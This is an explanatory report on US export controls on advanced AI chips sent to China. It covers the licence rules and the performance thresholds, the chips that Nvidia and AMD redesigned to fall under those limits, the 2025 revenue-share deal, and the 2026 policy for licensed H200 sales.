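# US export controls on AI chips to China and how chip vendors respond

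## The chips, the rules and the aim of the controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. A company needs a licence to ship a restricted chip there from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules. For the most powerful chips, BIS refuses by default. To keep selling to China, chip vendors have designed slower chips that fall within the limits, applied for licences, sold server processors that are mostly unrestricted, and signed longer supply agreements. Chinese users have also gained access to restricted chips through smugglers and rented foreign data centres, and Chinese firms have built their own chips.

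Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the hardware it needs. The US chip controls are the largest real-world example, so how vendors and buyers respond is some of the best evidence on whether it works.

### What the chips do

A common AI server design has two central processing units (CPUs) and eight graphics processing units (GPUs). The CPUs are general-purpose processors that run the operating system, move data and execute ordinary programs. The GPUs do many multiplications in parallel, which make up most of an AI model's computation. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside each GPU feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. "Accelerator" is the broader term for GPUs and other chips that do the same job.

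When someone asks a chatbot to summarize a long document, the request reaches the CPU first. According to *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026), the CPU cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), schedules the request alongside those of other users, and launches the small programs that run on the GPU. The GPU then processes the whole prompt at once. This phase, called prefill, produces a cache of intermediate results that the model needs for every later token. In the next phase, decode, the GPU generates the answer one token at a time. For each one, it must fetch the cache and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) identifies HBM bandwidth as the limit on decode speed.

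Rough arithmetic shows how much the two phases differ. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 5,000 gigabytes a second. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A prompt of 2,000 tokens therefore needs 280 trillion operations, which take 0.28 seconds. Reading the weights once takes only 0.014 seconds, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Generating one token of the answer takes the same 0.014 seconds of reading but only 0.00014 seconds of arithmetic. The chip's multipliers are therefore idle about 99% of the time, and a single user gets at most about 70 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each user still has a separate cache, and *AI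 Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth limits the work on those caches at any batch size.

In mainstream software, control returns to the CPU after every token so that it can update the batch and dispatch the next round of work. Profiling studies cited in *Blink* (2026) found that this scheduling can take up to half of the total response time on fast accelerators, though newer software hides part of that time by overlapping it with the GPU's work. The CPU has more to do when a model acts as an agent, because agents take many steps and call tools, such as web search or a command line, that run on CPUs. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that tool processing on the CPU took up to 88% of the total delay. That figure is for work that relies heavily on tools, not ordinary chat, but it suggests that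 a data centre full of agents needs much more CPU capacity than one that serves a chatbot.

All of this is inference, which means running a finished model. Training comes first and builds the model from data, often on thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. It processes all the tokens of a text at once, so it resembles prefill, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) points out. A regulatory cap on arithmetic speed therefore slows training and prefill but has little effect on decode, which only a cap on memory would slow.

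Few firms supply these chips:

- Nvidia, of California, sells most of the world's AI GPUs.
- AMD is its nearest American rival in GPUs and also a large seller of server CPUs.
- Intel is the long-established maker of server CPUs, with a small business in accelerators.
- Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs the Ascend accelerators, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

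Nvidia and AMD design their chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. A US export rule that covered only goods shipped from the US would therefore miss most of the trade.

### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS draw up a list of controlled products and require a licence to export them. It also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and take comments before acting, which is probably one reason the chip rules have changed so often and at such short notice.

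How strictly a licence requirement limits exports depends on the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other reviewing agencies use to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they judge each one on its merits against stated conditions. The policy also affects how many companies apply, because few bother when they expect a refusal. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that the change will bring in 100 more applications a year.

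Unlike those product-based rules, the Entity List restricts exports according to the buyer. It names foreign organisations to which exports of most US technology need a licence, whatever the product's speed. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The list covers only the entities it names, and companies can restructure to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, reportedly along with some research teams and chip design capabilities. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed licensing technology from US firms. BIS can also act on one company at a time, as it did in April 2025 when it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip slowed down for the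 Chinese market, now needed a licence.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to Shenzhen needs a US licence even though it never enters the United States. The rule extends US export law to goods that a foreign company makes with certain US technology, software or equipment. It covers practically every advanced chip, because practically every factory that can make one relies on American design software and American machines. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the rule to Huawei, covering any firm that used US technology to make Huawei's chips. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) extended it to foreign-made AI chips generally, and in December 2024 BIS applied it to foreign-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) too.

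The rule is effective only while nobody can build an advanced chip without American inputs. Japanese and Dutch companies make some of the essential machines, so the United States has had to negotiate with their governments for matching controls.

At first, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy chips that their parents could not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this in 2023 by requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad for three more years. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power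 over a network falls outside the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in a Malaysian data centre even though nobody could ship those chips to it.

### What the controls are for

The official reason for the controls has always been military. The October 2022 announcement tied advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems, faster military planning and human rights abuses, and a year later BIS added electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. The controls also cover civilian buyers, which US officials justify by pointing to what they call military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of drawing commercial technology into the armed forces. They argue that a chip sold to an internet company can end up serving the army, so exempting internet companies would leave the army a way to get chips.

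The other aim is to keep a technological lead over China. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech given three weeks before the first rules, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously thought it enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead", but that in advanced logic and memory chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that BIS used the same phrase in its public briefing on the new rules.

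The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) named two objectives: to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare, and to impair its development of a domestic chip industry. These objectives can conflict. Refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China slows Chinese AI, but it also removes Chinese chipmakers' strongest competitor from their home market. How much this matters is disputed. The Congressional Research Service observes that China was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls began in 2022. Its national chip policy dates from 2014 and aims for a world-leading industry by 2030.

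The second Trump administration also wanted to preserve an American lead but drew different conclusions about how to do so. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to "maintain global AI dominance" while dropping a major set of controls. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that selling the H200 to China under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". American leadership has thus been used to justify both refusing sales and allowing them. The two sides disagree because supporters of sales expect Chinese firms to come to rely on American suppliers, while opponents expect the chips to fill a gap that China's own industry cannot yet fill.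 Any assessment of the controls depends on which of these aims is used to judge them.

### The steps so far

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- October 2023: BIS changes the test for which chips it restricts, catching models that Nvidia had designed to pass the old one.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
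- January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, which sorts the world into three tiers: close allies exempt, most countries under caps, China and a few others shut out.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with it.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds.
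- January 2026: BIS opens the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips.

The November 2026 rule took effect on the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,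 with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Congress may go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill that would extend export law to cover remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China and have the Commerce Department track where the chips go.

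## How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on a calculation anyone can do from the manufacturer's data sheet. The limits are in classification 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on the US list of controlled products.

### The 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be 4,800 or more. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more in both directions combined, excluding traffic to working memory.

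These numbers closely match those of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992 (624 times 8), and a chip-to-chip link of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The link matters because training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. A chip with all of the A100's arithmetic speed and a slightly slower link needed none, and Nvidia soon made one for China.

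A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the test could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the bandwidth condition, so enough arithmetic speed now triggers the licence requirement regardless of bandwidth. In a reply to a commenter in the same document, BIS wrote that it was keeping the bandwidth parameter, but the regulation it adopted has no such parameter, and its press release announced the removal.

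### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule also tidied up the measure of speed. Commenters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and BIS agreed. Its replacement, total processing performance (TPP), counts one specific step, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

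TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The factor of 2 in the formula follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their results are added together, and if it supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

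Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes number formats comparable, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying each figure, in trillions, by its bit length gives 4,992. A limit on operations per second alone would need a separate threshold for every format.

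The other mistake is to calculate TPP from a chip's sparse rate. Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros in models where half of the weights, in a regular pattern, are zero, and the data sheet lists the resulting rate, which is twice as high. BIS counts only dense operations, meaning the rate with nothing skipped. Nvidia lists the H200's sparse rate, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would give a TPP of 31,664. Manuals.plus' *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a copy of the data sheet for the H200's predecessor, includes a footnote stating that the rates are half as high without sparsity. The H200's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

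### Performance density and the current limits

A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer replace one restricted chip with several small ones. BIS added a second measure in 2023 to prevent this:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area, measured in square millimetres, includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced chips. A vendor therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older dies to the package.

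For example, the A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. Suppose that Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but its density would still be 6.0, and BIS would still restrict it. The limits for data-centre chips are:

- **3A090.a, the stricter class:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
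- **3A090.b:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

When BIS introduced the second class, it let sellers notify it of a planned shipment to China instead of applying for a licence. BIS then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence.

Nvidia's H20 falls just outside both classes. Its widely reported peak of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. BIS therefore had to write to Nvidia individually in April 2025 to require a licence for it.

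Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The exemption is meant for products such as gaming cards. It depends partly on how the vendor markets the chip, so measurements alone can't determine whether a chip qualifies.

Contract chipmakers, which make chips to other companies' designs, may not know a chip's TPP, and a customer could understate it. Since 2025, BIS has told contract chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. A data sheet from an approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption. So can a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package, if the chipmaker packages the chip outside China or an approved packaging company does. For chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. For comparison, the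 A100 has about 54 billion transistors. The chipmaker can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its process.

Chip designers based in Taiwan and certain other places have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status if they want factories to keep accepting their data sheets. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline from April 2026.

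### The January 2026 limits

The case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 uses a second, much higher set of limits. To qualify, a chip exported from the United States must have a TPP under 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is ordinary working memory and includes HBM, so the bandwidth limit restricts how fast the chip can read its memory. Other conditions also apply, including testing in the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that foreign-made chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country for this testing.

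The table applies both limits to six chips. All the rates are dense.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 624 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
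| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

Only the B200 exceeds the limits, and it exceeds both. The H100 is below both, although some summaries of the rule list it as above them. Nvidia lists the same 8-bit rate for the H100 as for the H200, and slower memory. Using the sparse rate would put the H100 over 21,000, but it would also put the H200 over, and BIS names the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies.

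BIS's other example is the MI325X, whose TPP is within 0.4% of the limit. BIS probably chose 21,000 with that chip in mind. It also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so vendors cannot design a new chip to fit just under the limits.

The B200's row is the least certain. Its arithmetic rates come from a personal web page, the-dsvolk's *NVIDIA DC chips comparison*, which labels them all as sparse. That label is unreliable, because the page lists the H100's dense rate for 16-bit but its sparse rate for 8-bit. The table treats the B200's rate as dense. If it were sparse, the B200's TPP would be 18,000, but its memory bandwidth would still disqualify it.

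### What the measure misses

TPP ignores memory, which is a serious gap for inference. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but 19% more memory bandwidth. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the H100 needs about 0.021 seconds to read the weights for each token and the H20 about 0.018, so the H20 can give a single user up to 57 tokens a second against the H100's 48. The H20 is slower at processing prompts. At peak speed, it takes 0.95 seconds to process a 2,000-token prompt, compared with 0.14 for the H100. The H20 may therefore be the better chip for a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions, despite its much lower TPP.

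The amount of memory matters as well as its speed, since a chip with more memory can serve more users at once. Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA H200 Tensor Core GPU*, a reseller's page with Nvidia's marketing text, claims that one version of the H200 runs language models 1.8 times as fast as the previous generation, with 1.5 times the memory and 1.2 times the bandwidth. The speedup is a vendor's best case, but the extra memory and bandwidth would not raise the chip's TPP.

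BIS has partly closed this gap. 3A090.c restricts HBM sold separately if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. It exempts HBM already in the same package as a processor if the package's main job is processing, so it did not stop sales of the H20, which has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second. The January 2026 policy limits a complete chip's memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second, but it does not cap memory capacity or chip-to-chip bandwidth, which applicants only have to report. This may leave a loophole, because memory that a chip reaches through its links to other chips counts towards chip-to-chip bandwidth and not towards the memory bandwidth limit.

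Buyers can also combine many chips. About seven H20s match the TPP of one H100, and since 2023 the rules have not limited link speed for chips below the thresholds. The density limit doesn't prevent this approach, but it makes buyers pay for more silicon, power and cabling to get the same performance. The density limit also doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. If Nvidia cut the A100 into four chips instead of three, each would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside 3A090 entirely, however dense it was. BIS presumably set a minimum to avoid restricting small, ordinary chips.

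A separate control applies to the whole machine. It requires a licence for many products going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). Roughly 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. But AI work mostly uses shorter numbers, so a cluster of chips with little 64-bit or 32-bit capacity could be very useful for AI without meeting the definition.

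Software affects how much work a chip with a given TPP can do. The formula uses the highest rate that the manufacturer advertises, but real programs run well below it because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If better software raises a training run from 30% of peak speed to 45%, the same chips do 50% more work in the same time, with no change in TPP. Shorter number formats have a similar effect. A developer who gets a model to work at 4 bits instead of 16 can do four times as many operations per second on an A100, but the chip's TPP is still 4,992.

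## Chips redesigned to stay under the limits

Nvidia first responded to the controls by reducing whichever specification the current rule measured and leaving most of the chip unchanged. AMD and Intel did the same. The table lists the main chips that resulted.

| Chip | Based on | What the vendor cut | Sold to China without a US licence | What ended the sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | A100 | Chip-to-chip link | Late 2022 to October 2023 | New US rule |
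| Nvidia H800 | H100 | Chip-to-chip link | Early 2023 to October 2023 | New US rule |
| Nvidia H20 | H100 family | Arithmetic | Early 2024 to April 2025 | US licence requirement |
| AMD MI308 | MI300 family | Arithmetic | Until April 2025 | US licence requirement |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | Workstation card | Memory bandwidth | July to September 2025 | Chinese order to buyers |

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

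In August 2022, before BIS published its first rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences to export the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia had been expecting $400 million of sales there that quarter, according to Fortune (2023). It had a replacement, the A800, in production almost at once. According to a Chinese distributor's specification sheet reported by eeNews Europe, the A800 matched the A100 except that its link to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

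The H800 followed in early 2023. TechPowerUp put the chip's link speed at 300 gigabytes a second, half that of the plug-in card version of the H100. According to Data Center Dynamics, Nvidia would not say exactly how the H800 differed from the H100, but it confirmed to reporters that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. Intel made a similar version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator for China.

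A slower link between chips lengthens training, but usually by much less than the cut in bandwidth. Suppose chips spend 20% of each training step exchanging data and do nothing else during that time. Cutting the link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second makes the exchange take 1.5 times as long, so the whole step takes 10% longer. Halving the link makes the step 20% longer. Developers can reduce this delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating. For inference on a model that fits on one chip, the link hardly matters.

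BIS ended sales of both chips in October 2023 by dropping the bandwidth condition. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, the old rule had hindered large clusters but had not limited the performance of individual processors. Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 for about a year and the H800 for just over six months.

### Less arithmetic: the H20 and MI308

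The new rule was based on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia reduced that next. It designed three chips for China: the H20 for large models and the smaller L20 and L2. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the chips' specifications and concluded that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both peak performance and performance density.

Nvidia cut performance much more for the H20 than for its earlier export chips. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so a training run that takes 30 days on H100s would take about 200 days on the same number of H20s at the same efficiency.

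Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, so the chip remained useful for inference and can generate text for a single user somewhat faster than the H100. It loses this advantage when serving many users at once. For a model with one-byte weights, each weight the chip reads takes two operations per user in the batch. At peak rates, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. The H20 is therefore faster for batches of up to about 44 users, but at 300 users the H100 is almost seven times as fast.

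That calculation leaves out each user's separate cache, and these caches can account for much of the memory traffic in long conversations. The H20 therefore suits services with long contexts and moderate batches, which cover much of what people want from a chatbot or an agent.

AMD's chip for China was the MI308. Because AMD could sell it without a licence under the 2023 rule, its TPP must have been below 4,800, less than a quarter of the MI325X's. China was AMD's second-largest market in 2024, with revenue of $6.23 billion, more than 24% of the company's total, according to the broadcaster KELO. That figure covers all of AMD's products, including CPUs.

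### The licence requirement of April 2025

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the roughly ten weeks before 9 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue for the whole quarter, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. On that day the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not limited either kind of bandwidth.

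According to a Nvidia filing reported by TipRanks, the government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes one group's claim that Tencent was already running H20s at a site for training a large model, and that this probably broke the existing supercomputer controls. If Tencent was using H20s this way, they were useful for training in large enough numbers, despite their slow arithmetic.

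On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had made the H20 for China, so it was left with stock and purchase commitments that it could not easily use elsewhere. It first estimated the loss at $5.5 billion but recorded $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials. Nvidia (2025) told investors that it was also unable to ship H20 chips worth $2.5 billion that quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from 73.0% to 60.5%. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, and AMD (2025) took about $800 million in charges, which pushed it into an operating loss for the quarter.

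A vendor that designs a chip for a single restricted market risks losses like these because it commits to production long before the chips are ready, and the rule may change in the meantime.

### The 15% deal

The administration reversed itself in July, three months after stopping the sales. In August, after President Trump met Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China in exchange for licences. The broadcaster KRDO called this an unprecedented quid pro quo.

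The government never wrote the deal into a regulation. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) states only that US officials expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% or more. Nvidia had warned investors that such a payment could expose it to litigation. That concern was reasonable, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The later H200 policy avoids some of this difficulty by collecting the money as an import tariff.

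Nvidia received its licences in August but made only about $60 million from H20 sales under them by the end of its fiscal year in January 2026, so the sum at stake, 15 percent of that, was only about $9 million. In the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia made about $650 million by selling H20s to a customer outside China. That customer could presumably have bought faster chips, so the H20 must have been worth buying at some price even without export controls.

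### Beijing's guidance and the RTX Pro 6000D

Sales stayed low after August largely because the Chinese government discouraged them. After US lawmakers proposed making vendors build tracking features into their chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese regulators also asked companies to justify buying H20s instead of domestic chips, according to the Financial Times' *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (2025).

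Nvidia had introduced another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, during Huang's visit to Beijing in July. It used the Blackwell design, the generation after the H100's, but it was a workstation card with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, so it lacked the fast memory that had made the H20 attractive. Nvidia had little choice, because the April requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth. The card could still run AI models, and Nvidia also promoted it for automated manufacturing.

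The United States never banned the card, but Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told Alibaba and other companies in September 2025 to stop testing it and cancel their orders. The account comes from unnamed sources, but Nvidia has since confirmed in its filings that the Chinese government discouraged customers from buying its data-centre products, including those designed to comply with US rules.

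Two days before those reports, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its Mellanox purchase by offering China "degraded products". China had approved the purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. US law required Nvidia to degrade the products, so further redesigns could not satisfy both governments.

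Global Trade Alert (2025), which tracks trade restrictions, lists later reported measures against foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres (November 2025) and an Nvidia gaming card (May 2026). A Chinese agency has also endorsed standards for how much computing an accelerator does per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. A minimum for the second ratio would hurt the H20 in particular, because at peak speed it does 74 operations for each byte it can read from memory, compared with about 590 for the H100.

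Nvidia shipped no data-centre chips of the H100's generation to China in the three months to April 2026, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. It told investors that it could not make a competitive data-centre product that both the US and Chinese governments would approve, although it could still sell some gaming and workstation cards in China. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter.

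### Whether redesign defeats the controls

Critics say redesign lets vendors get around the rules by complying with the wording while still selling buyers most of the computing power the rules were supposed to deny. They are clearly right about the A800 and H800, as BIS in effect conceded when it changed the test. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later trained a leading model on H800s. Because the sales were legal, BIS could only stop further ones, not remove the chips already in China.

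The criticism is weaker for the H20 as a training chip. Cutting its arithmetic speed by 85% made training much more expensive, which was the purpose of the 2023 rule. But the rule hardly restricted inference, and training and inference overlap. Developers now do part of their training by having a model generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 is well suited to generating those answers.

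Nvidia argues that selling slower chips to China keeps Chinese developers writing software for American hardware. Most AI developers already use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting code. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Chinese developers have to do that work, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers and revenue. Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would profit if governments accepted this argument, though the argument could still be right.

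Chinese companies' purchases up to mid-2025 suggest that they still preferred Nvidia's chips to domestic ones. They spent $4.6 billion on H20s in ten weeks, even though Huawei already offered an alternative. Some of them may have been stocking up in case of a ban. Several companies then planned to order tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds. Tom's Hardware attributed that card's weak sales to government pressure, although early reports had described demand as lukewarm. Beijing also told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, which would not have been necessary if they had already preferred domestic ones.

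The argument fails because it assumes that the Chinese government would let its companies stay dependent on American chips. Beijing tightened its guidance in August and September 2025, just when Washington was allowing H20 sales again. Nvidia now says that its exclusion from China has helped its competitors attract more developers and customers, as it had predicted. But US controls were not the only cause of that exclusion, because the Chinese government was also blocking sales by then. Washington probably still made Beijing's decision easier. The April ban had shown Chinese buyers that the United States could cut off even a chip designed to comply with its rules, and the chip's reduced performance gave Chinese regulators a reason to complain.

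## Licensed sales of the H200 to Chinese companies

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers in China" if the US government received 25% of the sales. This was the same model American companies had been buying since 2024, with no reduction in speed for the Chinese market. It has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. According to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang.

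The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. A chip under the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth qualifies for case-by-case review only if the vendor also makes certifications about its supply, its customers and chip testing. Without these certifications, BIS still presumes it will refuse the license.

### What the vendor must certify

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The vendor must show that selling to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that the exports will not divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users. The second condition is very hard to meet if BIS reads it literally. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a line that makes H200s for China could often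 have made Blackwell chips for Americans. A vendor could meet the condition much more easily by selling chips already in stock.

The rule also caps the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau at half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers for domestic use, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so Nvidia can export one H200 to China or Macau for every two it has sold in the United States. BIS says the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but the cap serves that goal only loosely because it applies to each product separately. A vendor with two qualifying chips has two allowances, and a chip that sold well in the United States gets a larger one.

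Other conditions concern the buyer. The vendor must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, that nobody on the Entity List is involved, and that no such user will get remote access. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Buyers that rent out computing power also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. On a strict reading, it could not publish a model that it had trained on licensed H200s. It is unclear whether BIS reads the condition that way.

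Vendors pass on much of this information from the buyer. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts by methods it chooses. Confirming them for a data centre in China depends heavily on the cooperation of the buyer and the Chinese government.

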